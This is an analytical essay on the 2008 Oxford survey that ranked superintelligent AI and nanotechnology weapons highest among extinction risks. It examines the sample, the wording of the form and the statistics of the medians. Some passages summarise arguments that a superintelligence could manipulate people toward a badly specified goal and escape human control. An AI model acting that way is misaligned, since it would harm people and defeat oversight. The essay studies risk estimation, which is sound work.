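# Early expert surveys that ranked superintelligent AI among extinction risks, before 2015

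## What it means to ask experts for the chance of extinction

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference guessed the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. The median guess for human extinction was highest for superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology weapons, at 5% each.

Sandberg and Bostrom published those figures in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), a five-page report. Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which hosted the conference. They called the survey informal and told readers to take the results with a grain of salt. It was a rough form of expert elicitation, which means asking people with relevant knowledge to estimate probabilities that can't be calculated from data.

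### Why the number has to come from people

A fire insurer can estimate a house's risk of burning next year by dividing the number of houses that burn in its town each year by the number standing. Nobody can use this method for human extinction, the death of all humans, because it has never happened.

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence at best that its risk of extinction is low, as Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) explain in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the collection of essays launched at the conference. The residents of a town with no fire in a century have learned something about their risk, since they would have been there to see a fire. Extinction leaves no one to record it. Any people who look back over their past will find that they survived it, whether species-ending disasters are common or rare, so they cannot infer from survival alone which is true. We can roughly count the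 extinctions of other species. At least 99.9% of all species that ever lived have died out, and the Neanderthals, who made composite tools, disappeared from Europe between 33,000 and 24,000 years ago. These extinctions show that an intelligent species can vanish, but we can learn very little from them about the chance that a machine nobody has yet built will kill everyone by 2100.

Some possible causes of extinction leave data. Astronomers can work out from craters how often large asteroids strike. If impacts of some size have come once in a thousand years on average, with no trend or cycle, the chance of one next year is about 0.1%. Combining the impact rate for each size with an estimate of the damage gives a rate of extinctions. Bostrom and Cirkovic think an asteroid ten kilometres across would have a good chance of ending the human species. No comparable record exists for a terrorist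 attack with a biological weapon or the rise of a worldwide totalitarian regime, so analysts rely on analogy, plausibility and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic defend this approach, arguing that a researcher who studied only the risks with good data would ignore many of the largest.

Asking experts for the chance of extinction produces a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person expects something given what that person knows. For example, a traveller who cannot tell whether there is a lion in a cave may be right to stay out, even if the cave is empty. A guess of 5% for extinction by AI is a subjective probability too, so two informed people can answer 1% and 20% without either having miscalculated. The outcome will not show which of them was right, because both thought survival to 2100 most likely, and after an extinction no one would be left to check their answers.

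### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity survives it. Bostrom and Cirkovic choose not to set an exact threshold, but they say that a disaster that killed 10,000 people would not qualify, while one that killed 10 million or cost 10 trillion dollars would.

Extinction is a far narrower category than global catastrophe. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 was a global catastrophe that killed at least 20 to 50 million people, yet only 2–3% of those who fell ill died. Someone who is sure that another such pandemic will come before 2100 can consistently put the chance of extinction by pandemic close to zero. Even much worse disasters might not cause extinction. According to one disputed theory, the eruption of the Toba volcano in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago cut the human population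 to roughly 4,000, and the species recovered.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction, since billions of people might go on living under it. A person who gave extinction a 5% chance and permanent tyranny a 3% chance would answer 5% to a survey on extinction and 8% to a survey on existential catastrophe. Anyone who treated these as answers to the same question would see a disagreement where there is none.

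A ranking also needs to divide disasters by risk source, the cause to which a person assigns a disaster, such as AI, war or an engineered pandemic. These sources can overlap. If an AI system set off a nuclear war, the deaths could be counted under either AI or war. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that their own sorting is often arbitrary; they put AI among the risks from unintended consequences and nanotechnology among the risks from hostile acts. They also insist that anyone who wants to rank risks must first define them clearly. Their cautionary example is a 2007 World Economic Forum list, where one risk to rich countries was that obesity, diabetes and heart disease would "become widespread", though by most standards they already were. Sandberg and Bostrom's report, however, does not define superintelligent AI.

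### Superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology around 2008

Superintelligent AI usually means a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Fear of it predates the survey by four decades. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve itself would then find further improvements, and would keep doing so until it far surpassed human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

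Eliezer Yudkowsky also wrote the AI chapter of the 2008 book. As Bostrom and Cirkovic summarise it, he asked readers to picture a superintelligence as a very powerful optimisation process, one that can find the rare courses of action that lead to its goal, whatever that is. Such a system could manipulate the world, including people, to reach that goal. Its designers might give it a goal that looked attractive but turned out to be terrible when fully pursued, or they might choose a good goal but make a technical mistake in building it in. Yudkowsky argued that the jump from human level to far beyond it could be very sudden, which would leave little time to correct either error. Someone could expect a sudden jump and still think it is a long way off.

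None of this shows that the outcome would be extinction rather than, say, a hundred million deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic suggest a reason it might be. They contrast AI with wars and plagues, which can kill any number of people. With superintelligence as Yudkowsky imagined it, they write, people may be either completely safe or doomed, with little chance of anything in between. A respondent who agreed would think AI nearly as likely to cause extinction as to kill at least a hundred million people.

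Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing, means hypothetical machines that build objects atom by atom. K. Eric Drexler was the first to describe it in detail. It has little to do with the nanotechnology in existing laboratories and products. Phoenix and Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, judged that most nanoscale technologies pose no significant global catastrophic risk, but they worried about molecular manufacturing. The factories they had in mind would contain millions of microscopic tools and could build more factories. Production could therefore grow very fast and very cheaply, and the products could include weapons that no one can make by other means.

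This could lead to extinction through war. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, their talk at the 2008 conference, Treder and Phoenix listed a fast arms race leading to global war among the dangers. According to an essay in the archives of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, nuclear weapons produced a stalemate but self-replicating factories would not. Two roughly equal rivals would each feel pressure to begin a full military build-up before the other, and once arms had reached high levels, the side that struck first would have the advantage. The writer predicts the same if advanced AI runs weapons production without people. For that writer at least, the two risks that later tied at the top of the Oxford list overlapped.

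Neither technology existed in 2008, and Bostrom and Cirkovic put the danger from both at that time at virtually zero. Doubts about nanotechnology have persisted. Chris Phoenix still described its catastrophic risks as longer-term concerns in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014), and Umbrello and Baum (2018) noted in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that atomically precise manufacturing did not exist and might not be feasible.

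An estimate of the extinction risk from a technology that does not exist yet combines two guesses: whether anyone will build it by a given date, and what will happen if they do. The second is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another happens. A respondent who gives superintelligent AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it arrives, puts the overall risk at 5%. So does a respondent who gives it a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. The first has reason to care mostly about preparation and the second might think only prevention matters, but a table of overall probabilities shows the same number for both. Some surveys ask for the conditional probability directly. In 2012–13 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers what would follow if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came to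 exist. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

### The institute, the book and the conference

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, at first for three years, to study large questions about humanity's prospects. James Martin provided the initial money through the Oxford school that now carries his name. Sandberg (2024) says that his insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is neither unbiased nor complete. It describes a small institute that in its early years had three salaried researchers besides the director and spent much of its effort on the ethics of human enhancement. AI was already one of the risks that most concerned its members, but it became a main subject of their research only after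 2009, when the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk outgrew the rest.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits the institute with the concept of existential risk.

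*Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic, came out on 3 July 2008. Specialists wrote its 22 chapters, which cover supervolcanoes, climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and totalitarian government, as well as insurance and the biases that distort thinking about disaster. The editors put these subjects in one volume because attention is scarce and prevention costs money, so somebody has to compare the risks, and people who look at dangers one at a time may fix on whichever has caught the public imagination. They did not make the comparison themselves, and warned readers not to take the number of pages on a risk as a sign of how serious they thought it. Baum (2009) admired the collection in a review for *Risk Analysis*, but wrote that its most glaring omission in method was the lack of methods for assessing expert opinion, such as expert elicitation.

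The conference ran from 17 to 20 July at Oxford's Saïd Business School and began with a keynote lecture and a reception for the book. Many of the speakers had written chapters for it. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* notice lists the topics as nuclear terrorism, comets, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, social collapse and several more. It doesn't list AI, although Yudkowsky gave a talk on it. In an interview published two weeks before the conference (Patterson 2008, *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*), Bostrom gave two examples of powerful new technologies that bring new risks: advanced nanotechnology and superintelligent machines. The participants later ranked these two highest. Perhaps the arguments persuaded them, or perhaps the people who travelled to Oxford for such a conference already agreed with its organiser, and the percentages fit both explanations.

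### Why surveys report a median

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median is 5% and the average is about 21%, with 18 of those 21 points coming from the last person. Guesses about extinction tend to scatter over several powers of ten, with a few very high answers, so an average mostly reflects the most alarmed respondent. If the person who said 90% changed their answer to 20%, the average would fall to about 7% and the median would stay at 5%.

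A median hides the spread of the answers. Five people who all said 5% would produce the same median as the five above, even though they agreed completely. Sandberg and Bostrom showed the spread by plotting each answer as a grey dot, with the median as a bar. The tie at 5% in their survey means only that the two risks had the same median, which could happen even if no respondent thought them equally likely.

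### Questions to put to a ranking

Anyone who meets a table of extinction risks, whether from 2008 or last month, can ask the following.

- Who answered, out of how many, and what exactly did the form ask? The wording has to settle the cause, the severity and the deadline. A 5% chance before 2100, spread evenly over the 92 years from 2008, comes to about 1 in 1,800 per year, which sounds like a different claim.
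- How did the order come out of the answers? Ranking by a billion deaths instead of extinction, or by something other than the median, may change it.
- Did other people who ranked the same dangers at about that time reach the same order, and had they come to it independently?
- What did surveys about AI alone find? They cannot say whether AI ranks above war, but they can show whether 5% was an unusual figure, provided that they asked about the same outcome.
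- What reason is there to trust a guess about an event that no one has seen?
- Does the order hold up when someone repeats the exercise with more people and stricter rules? The nearest thing to such a test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. Its organisers had experts estimate the risks source by source, alongside superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

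## Who answered the 2008 Oxford survey and what they were asked

Sandberg and Bostrom write that an informal survey was circulated among participants at the conference, but they do not give the number of respondents, the response rate or a breakdown by field. To find out whose guesses produced the 5% for superintelligent AI, readers have to piece the sample together from the list of speakers, the programme and what a few people wrote afterwards.

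### How many people answered

The only available figure for the number of respondents is 13. MichaelA (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, found it in an appendix to a later review and pointed out that the original report doesn't give the number. The review, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, collected 67 published claims about how likely various disasters are.

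MichaelA is the researcher Michael Aird, who also built the spreadsheet that his post introduces. In a note there, Aird (2020) quotes the same appendix as stating that the 2008 predictions had no time frame. He thinks this is wrong, though he isn't certain. The evidence supports him. Sandberg and Bostrom write in their first sentence that people guessed at disasters "before 2100", and the Future of Humanity Institute repeats the deadline on its web page about the report. Reviewers who missed the deadline may also have miscounted the participants, so the reported figure of 13 is not established.

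The number may come from counting the dots in Sandberg and Bostrom's plots, which have one dot for each answer. That would give the number of people who answered a particular line of the form. Sandberg and Bostrom left out non-responses, so anyone who skipped the AI line has no dot there, and the count can differ between lines. They warn that some people who left a blank may have meant zero.

If the figure of 13 respondents is right, few of the people at the conference answered the survey. The institute's list of speakers has 25 names and omits Bostrom, who opened the proceedings. Thirteen responses would be about half the number of speakers, without counting anyone who only came to listen. The report gives no attendance figure, but Ronald Bailey described the first evening's audience as small in his article for Reason, *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*

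The "participants" were not necessarily all experts. The Future of Humanity Institute promised "a number of leading experts" on its website, with a registration link underneath, so some attendees may have had no special knowledge of any of the risks. Bailey attended as a reporter, and the institute paid his travel costs. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say whether they filled in the form themselves, or whether both speakers and audience members received it.

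The sample size matters more because people took the results seriously. Aird would bet that most readers of his post had already seen an extinction risk estimate from this survey, and he believes such estimates contributed to his own career change.

### The people in the room

The Future of Humanity Institute published its speakers' names and positions. The 25 speakers are grouped below by the subject they worked on or spoke about.

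| Subject | Speakers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Space and physics | Adams, Cirkovic, Dar, Mangano, Morrison, Napier | 6 |
| Economics, law, sociology, insurance and policy | Hanson, Hughes, Rayner, Taylor, Tickell, Wiener | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons and terrorism | Ackerman, Cirincione, Potter | 3 |
| Disease, biosecurity and ecology | Nouri, Oxford, Wills | 3 |
| Methods for estimating risk | Hillerbrand, Ord, Sandberg | 3 |
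| Molecular nanotechnology | Phoenix, Treder | 2 |
| AI | Yudkowsky | 1 |
| Climate | Frame | 1 |

Some of these speakers could be grouped differently, but most would not count as AI specialists under any grouping. Yudkowsky came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation devoted to the dangers and promise of advanced AI. No speaker held a post in a computer science department.

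The conference programme (Future of Humanity Institute, 2008) lists 21 talks, including the keynote. Friday's talks were mostly about disaster in general, including insurance, ecology, social collapse and the errors people make when they think about the end of the world. Saturday began with four talks on asteroids, comets, exploding stars and the distant future of the universe, followed by talks on influenza, biosecurity, nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Yudkowsky spoke on AI at 10.25 on Sunday, the last morning, and Treder and Phoenix spoke on molecular manufacturing at 11.35. The two topics had 95 minutes in total. After lunch Dave Frame spoke on climate change, and the conference closed at three.

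Sandberg and Bostrom do not say when participants filled in the survey. If they did so on Thursday evening, they had not yet heard any of the talks. If they did so at the close on Sunday, they had heard the talks on superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons a few hours earlier, and the talk on nuclear war most of a day earlier. The recent talks could well have raised the estimates for AI and nanotechnology weapons, which tied for first, but nobody can show this without knowing when the survey took place.

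### What the speakers told them

The speakers on older dangers mostly said that their subject would not kill everyone. Joseph Cirincione, who ran a foundation working against nuclear weapons, described an unauthorized missile launch by a single Russian submarine. By Bailey's account in Reason's *The End of Humanity*, it would immediately kill 7 million Americans, and an American reply would kill 8 to 12 million Russians. A full exchange would immediately kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. The combined toll of 133 to 286 million is far above the survey's lowest death toll of one million and far below its middle one of one billion. For the toll to reach a billion, many people elsewhere would also have to die, probably of hunger after smoke dimmed the sun and ruined harvests. Bailey writes that the nuclear speakers accepted that neither nuclear war nor nuclear terrorism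 could cause human extinction.

In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), the astronomer William Napier said an impact was unlikely to cause the prompt extinction of humankind, though he thought the record might be incomplete. Frame noted that talk of climate change as an existential risk went well beyond established scientific knowledge.

According to Bailey, Yudkowsky told the audience that an AI could run a million times faster than a brain and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He said that if the AI were unfriendly, humanity would have no final battle to fight and nowhere to hide, and that we would get only one chance to build a friendly one. Treder and Phoenix warned of a first strike with nanotechnology weapons, and Phoenix thought attack looked much easier than defence.

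The order of the medians matches what the speakers told the audience. The speakers may have been right and the respondents recognized it, or respondents with no view of their own may have written down what the speakers implied. An astronomer can draw on years of research to check a claim about comets, but has little basis for checking one about superintelligent AI.

Respondents don't seem to have simply copied their host. Bailey's summary of Bostrom's opening speech gives the biggest risks as nuclear war, plagues made with biotechnology and nanotechnology arms races. It doesn't include AI, though Bailey may have shortened the list. Sandberg, the survey's co-author, gave his own impression four days after the conference closed in a blog post, Sandberg (2008), *Yaaay! We're doomed!*. He wrote that the top existential concerns seemed to be "bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and 'other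 bangs'", where "other bangs" meant extinction events that nobody had thought of yet. His list differs slightly from the survey's results, in which engineered pandemics had the fourth-highest median for extinction, behind war. He also warned that asking people for likelihoods invites bias and politics, and leads them to confuse how probable something is with how much it concerns them.

One of the methods talks may have directly affected the respondents' estimates. Hillerbrand, Sandberg and Ord argued that an expert's calculation of a very small probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning contains a serious error, a calculated risk of one in a billion is not very reassuring. A respondent persuaded by this would hesitate to put the risk from a technology that nobody understood at 0.001%. That would tend to raise estimates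 for superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology more than for natural pandemics, which have a long record.

### Who goes to a conference on catastrophe

People who spent several days in July at a conference on global catastrophic risks probably thought such catastrophes more likely than their neighbours did. Aird makes the general point that the people who estimate existential risks are typically those most concerned about them, so they have been selected for pessimism. The respondents were also selected by whether they filled in the form. Aird quotes Millett and Snyder-Beattie, two researchers on biological risks, who objected that the survey did not account for response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from the people who don't.

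The median estimate of the total risk of extinction before 2100 was 19%. A group chosen without regard to its interest in catastrophe would probably have given a lower figure, which is a good reason to distrust this one. Nobody can say how much lower, because no one gave such a group the same form at the time.

The ranking of the risks is less sensitive to who attended than the estimates themselves. If everyone at Oxford was four times as worried about every risk as an ordinary informed person, dividing the medians by four would lower superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons from 5% to 1.25% and all wars from 4% to 1%, without changing their order. Selection changes the ranking only if it raises the estimates for some risks more than others. That may have happened here, because anyone can worry about war without ever hearing of the Future of Humanity Institute, but a person who already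 worried about superintelligent AI in 2008 was quite likely to know of the institute and want to attend its conference.

The speakers' list suggests that few respondents were AI specialists, since most of the speakers studied asteroids, weapons, disease or society. If the respondents were like them, AI enthusiasts alone could not have produced the median for AI, which was more than a quarter as large as the median for all risks together. The list also makes it unlikely that the result came from experts rating their own subject as the most dangerous. If they had all done so, the two nanotechnology speakers and the one AI speaker would have been heavily outnumbered.

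But the same fact makes the 5% median less authoritative. An expert on comets is an outsider when estimating the danger from AI. They might dismiss the idea without much thought, in which case the median would have risen as they learned more, or they might accept a vivid argument without knowing the replies to it. The second seems at least as likely in a programme with one talk on AI and no speaker from mainstream AI research to answer it.

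Both lines of argument assume that the respondents resembled the attendees, which is a large assumption with only 13 forms. Five of the listed speakers (Hanson, Hillerbrand, Ord, Sandberg and Taylor) had posts at the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom, his co-editor Cirkovic, Yudkowsky, Treder and Phoenix bring to ten the number of people on the programme who either had close ties to the organisers or worked on one of the two top-ranked risks. The median of 13 answers is the seventh, so if seven of those ten had responded and each had put AI at 5% or more, the median would have been at least 5% whatever the other six answered. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published report does not rule it out, and the institute's staff were presumably among the most likely to return a form that their colleagues had handed out.

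### Twenty-five numbers

Sandberg and Bostrom published a table of results but not the survey form, so the wording below comes from the table. A respondent who left nothing blank gave 25 numbers, three for each of the eight risks (one per death toll) and one for the overall chance of extinction.

| Risk | Deaths that count | Where it overlaps with another line |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | Not specified | All wars, if armies use them |
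| Superintelligent AI | Total | Any line, if an AI uses that weapon |
| All wars, including civil wars | Total | Contains nuclear wars |
| Engineered pandemic | Single biggest | All wars, if someone releases it as a weapon |
| Nuclear wars | Total | Lies wholly inside all wars |
| Nanotech accident | Single biggest | None obvious |
| Natural pandemic | Single biggest | None, if people can tell its origin |
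| Nuclear terrorism | Total | Nuclear wars, if an attack starts one |

The deadline is the clearest part of the form. Sandberg explained in his blog post that one is needed because the chance of a giant meteor striking in any given year is minuscule, but over a long enough time a strike is almost certain unless someone prevents it. Without a deadline, two people who agreed about the risk could give very different answers because they had different periods in mind.

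The choice of 2100 also affected the order, because it left 92 years for superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology to be developed. Neither existed in 2008, so a respondent asked about extinction before 2015 would surely have put both near zero and ranked war above them.

The war lines on the form covered total deaths from all wars up to 2100, while the pandemic lines covered only the single biggest outbreak. If ten wars and ten pandemics each killed 200,000 people in that period, the wars would pass the first threshold, one million deaths, with a total of 2 million. The pandemics would not, because the largest would have killed only 200,000. The form therefore made it easier for war to reach a million deaths than for disease, so a comparison of the two in that column partly reflects how deaths were counted.

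The difference almost disappears for extinction. A series of wars that each kill 200,000 people would not end the species, because births replace the dead, so in practice a single war or outbreak would have to kill nearly everybody. A rare exception would be two engineered pandemics, the second of which kills the survivors of the first. This flaw therefore affects the ranking by extinction risk much less than it would affect a ranking by the risk of a million deaths.

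Because the lowest threshold was a million deaths, the answers also don't show how likely some smaller disasters are. Bailey reports that Ackerman cited one expert's estimate of a 50% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. Sandberg called a terrorist bomb "just a local mess", and a single crude bomb might kill far fewer than a million people, so a respondent could accept the 50% estimate and still give nuclear terrorism a low probability.

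### Deaths that belong to more than one line

The estimate for all wars included nuclear wars, so anyone who gave a 10% chance to a billion deaths in nuclear wars had to give at least 10% to a billion deaths in all wars. This overlap causes problems only if someone adds the two estimates. Other overlaps depended on how each respondent classified the deaths.

Respondents who pictured the global war that Treder and Phoenix feared might have counted its victims under nanotechnology weapons, all wars or both. If everyone had counted them under both, all wars could have ranked below nanotechnology weapons only if the weapons also killed people outside wars. Phoenix and Treder did mention such a case, in which individuals with their own small factories gain great destructive power. But it seems more likely that some respondents took "all wars" to mean wars with the weapons of 2008.

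Terrorism has the same problem. The day after the conference, many of the same people attended a policy workshop where William Potter discussed it. According to Tickell (2008), in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, Potter found it implausible that terrorists could threaten humanity with extinction in the near term by nuclear means. But he warned that they might trick a country's command system into believing that an enemy had launched a first strike. If the country fired back, terrorists would have started a nuclear war, and the form had no rule for whether to count the deaths under terrorism or war. Bostrom raised a similar difficulty at the workshop, saying that a terrorist attack might cause a limited number of deaths and the government's overreaction ten times as many or more.

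For every line of the survey, respondents had to decide whether to count deaths in a disaster's aftermath. Sandberg wrote that many disasters kill more people through the chaos that follows than directly. At the workshop, Robin Hanson, the economist who spoke on social collapse, compared a modern society to someone who trips on one stair and then falls down the whole flight. If an engineered virus killed 300 million people and the breakdown of trade starved a billion more, some respondents would have counted 300 million deaths for the pandemic and others 1.3 billion, enough to pass the billion mark.

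### One line for AI

The form has separate lines for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, for natural and engineered pandemics, and for nanotechnology weapons and accidents. Superintelligent AI has a single line that covers every way it could kill people. These include an accident in a system that works badly, misuse by a government or criminal who controls it, and loss of control, in which the AI pursues its own goal and nobody can stop it. Yudkowsky's talk was about loss of control, but a military respondent might have thought first of misuse.

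The form split nanotechnology into weapons and accidents but gave superintelligent AI a single line, which affects the tie for first place between AI and nanotechnology weapons. Suppose a person gave superintelligent AI 5% by adding 3% for loss of control, 1% for misuse and 1% for accidents. If the form had split AI in a similar way, none of this person's AI lines would have reached 5%, and nanotechnology weapons could have ranked first alone. A single line for nanotechnology could also have broken the tie in its favor, since it would have covered accidents as well as weapons. The ranking therefore partly reflects the choice of how finely to divide each subject.

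Treder and Phoenix further blurred the boundary by listing "radically enhanced intelligences" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing. If nanotechnology made possible a superintelligent machine that killed everyone, respondents could have put the deaths under either heading. The form did not define superintelligent AI.

The survey also did not ask respondents how likely they thought it was that anyone would build superintelligent AI by 2100. Bailey reported that Yudkowsky told the audience that the creation of an AI was essentially inevitable because nobody could control the spread of computers, and that existing machines were already powerful enough if researchers knew how to program them. Respondents who believed him could have given the same 5% estimate as those who doubted him, so readers cannot calculate the probability of extinction given superintelligent AI from the published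 medians. The nanotechnology questions have the same gap. Treder and Phoenix conceded in their abstract that nobody yet knew how long the technology would take.

### What the form left out

Four talks dealt with space and one with climate change, but the form has no line for either. It also has no line for supervolcanoes or for accidents in physics experiments, even though Michelangelo Mangano of the particle physics laboratory CERN had come to discuss fears about new high-energy experiments. Sandberg and Bostrom say they did not mean the list to include all the biggest risks. Their ranking covers only the eight risks they picked, so it cannot show that climate change or asteroids would have ranked lower.

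Sandberg's post gives some idea of how those risks might have ranked. He wrote that astronomical threats seemed to be receding, that nobody took physics disasters seriously, and that climate change was far milder than most of the disasters discussed. This is the impression of one participant, who was a member of the host institute.

Respondents could write in other risks. Several suggested a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, shortages of resources or ecological damage, and "other risks", including ones that nobody could know about. Sandberg argued for the last group in his blog post. Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations, and if that is because disasters destroy them, those disasters must be very big and hard to foresee, even for people who suspect they exist. Nobody can name such a risk in a survey, but respondents who believed in it could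 include it in their overall figure.

The form measured every disaster in deaths, so respondents who feared permanent tyranny, which might kill relatively few people, had no place to enter an estimate for it. In his talk, Treder also warned of this possibility, describing a world dictatorship in which everyone could be enslaved.

The remaining suggestions were a mixed collection:

- asteroid and comet impacts
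- bad management of crises
- high-tech attacks by a weaker enemy on societies that depend on fragile computer systems
- contamination of the Earth by space probes returning with foreign organisms
- electromagnetic pulses, which can destroy electronics over a wide area
- genocide and democide, the killing of people by their own government
- physics research
- a decline in quality assurance

Sandberg and Bostrom don't give probabilities for these risks or say how many people proposed each one. The list shows which risks some respondents felt were missing, but it gives no basis for ranking any of them against superintelligent AI.

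### What they would have told governments

The survey also asked for advice to policymakers. The most definite proposals concerned nuclear weapons. Several respondents wanted disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to cause an existential catastrophe. They also wanted weapons that were harder to launch by accident and smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium, the easiest material for terrorists to turn into a bomb. On biotechnology, respondents discussed global laws and enforcement, or an international body modelled on the United Nations' climate panel, and many were interested in better defences against misuse. Others suggested refuges, research on computer security and preparing for whole categories of disaster instead of one at a time.

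Some respondents would have avoided funding AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human thinking. Others proposed crash programmes in these technologies, so that the right people would have them first, understand the risks and perhaps use them against other dangers. Yudkowsky had similarly said that success with AI would reduce many other risks.

The workshop on 21 July produced six main recommendations for the British government, including doing more against the spread of highly enriched uranium and promoting an international process for assessing the risks of biotechnology. None of the six mentioned AI or nanotechnology. Experts can consistently rank a risk first without having agreed advice about it. Governments in 2008 could count warheads and lock up uranium, but nobody knew who would build superintelligent AI or when.

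## Deriving the 2008 ranking from the answers

Superintelligent AI tied for first in only one of the three columns that Sandberg and Bostrom published. The table below gives the median for each risk at each death toll, with its rank in that column in brackets.

| Risk | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% (5th) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 5% (joint 1st) |
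| Superintelligent AI | 10% (7th) | 5% (joint 5th) | 5% (joint 1st) |
| All wars | 98% (1st) | 30% (1st) | 4% (3rd) |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% (joint 3rd) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 2% (4th) |
| Nuclear wars | 30% (joint 3rd) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 1% (5th) |
| Nanotech accident | 5% (8th) | 1% (joint 7th) | 0.5% (6th) |
| Natural pandemic | 60% (2nd) | 5% (joint 5th) | 0.05% (7th) |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% (6th) | 1% (joint 7th) | 0.03% (8th) |
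| Overall risk | not asked | not asked | 19% |

### How the order changes with the death toll

AI ranks seventh by its estimated chance of killing a million people, below nuclear terrorism, but joint first by its estimated chance of causing human extinction. Natural pandemics fall in the ranking as the death toll rises. The median respondent thought it more likely than not that a single natural pandemic would kill a million people before 2100, but gave it only a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing everyone.

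Nanotechnology weapons and AI have the same median only for extinction. At the two lower death tolls, the median for nanotechnology weapons is at least twice as high, so using those columns to break the tie would put them first.

The top three medians in the extinction column are too close for their order to mean much. AI is one percentage point above all wars, and with about 13 answers, a single person could have reversed their order. Suppose 13 people had given AI 0, 0.1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. The median is the seventh answer, 5%. If one of the two people who answered 5% had answered 3%, the median would have been 3%, and AI would have come third. The gap between the top and the bottom of the column is much harder to attribute to the small sample, since the median for AI is more than 160 times the median for nuclear terrorism.

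Combining all three columns gives another ranking, by the minimum expected deaths from each risk. About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008, so a 4% chance of extinction from all wars contributes 268 million expected deaths. The 30% chance of at least a billion deaths includes that 4%, so the other 26% contributes at least 260 million. The remaining 68% chance of at least a million deaths, counted at a million, adds less than a million. The total for all wars is about 530 million, against 385 million for nanotechnology weapons, 335 million for AI and 214 million for engineered pandemics, which puts war first and AI third. The calculation is crude, because it treats medians as though one person had given them all and assumes every disaster kills the fewest people in its range.

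Which ranking is better depends partly on ethics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, argue that extinction is especially bad because it also prevents all future generations from existing. A reader who agrees would give the extinction column nearly all the weight, even though war is more likely to kill a billion people. Someone who counts only people alive at the time has good reason to put war at the top.

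### Few disasters, but total ones

AI ranks high for extinction because respondents thought an AI disaster would probably kill everyone if it happened. Dividing the median for each death toll by the median for the next lower toll gives a rough idea of how likely they thought a disaster was to grow from the lower toll to the higher one.

| Risk | From a million dead to a billion | From a billion dead to extinction | From a million dead to extinction |
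|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Nanotech accident | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 33% | 20% | 7% |
| All wars | 31% | 13% | 4% |
| Nuclear wars | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 7% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Natural pandemic | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |

The last column ranks the risks in nearly the same order as the extinction medians, although AI is now alone at the top. The figures for AI partly fit the idea, which Bostrom and Cirkovic took from Yudkowsky's chapter, that people facing a superintelligence may be either completely safe or doomed. But in these estimates, half of the AI disasters that kill a million people stop short of a billion, so the group as a whole seems to have allowed for smaller accidents too.

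These percentages can be compared with records of past wars. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Sandberg noted that many kinds of disaster have a fat tail, meaning their likelihood falls only slowly as their size grows, so the largest one accounts for most of the deaths. He thought there is probably a limit to how many people an earthquake can kill, because each strikes one region, but that a war could in principle kill everyone.

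Millett and Snyder-Beattie used such a formula, a power law, in which each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the likelihood of a war by the same proportion. The value they took from earlier research makes that cut about 61%, so a war that kills five billion people is about 3% as likely as one that kills a million. They also assumed that a tenth of biological wars on that scale would end in extinction. If the same is true of every kind of war, about 0.3% of wars with a million deaths would end in extinction.

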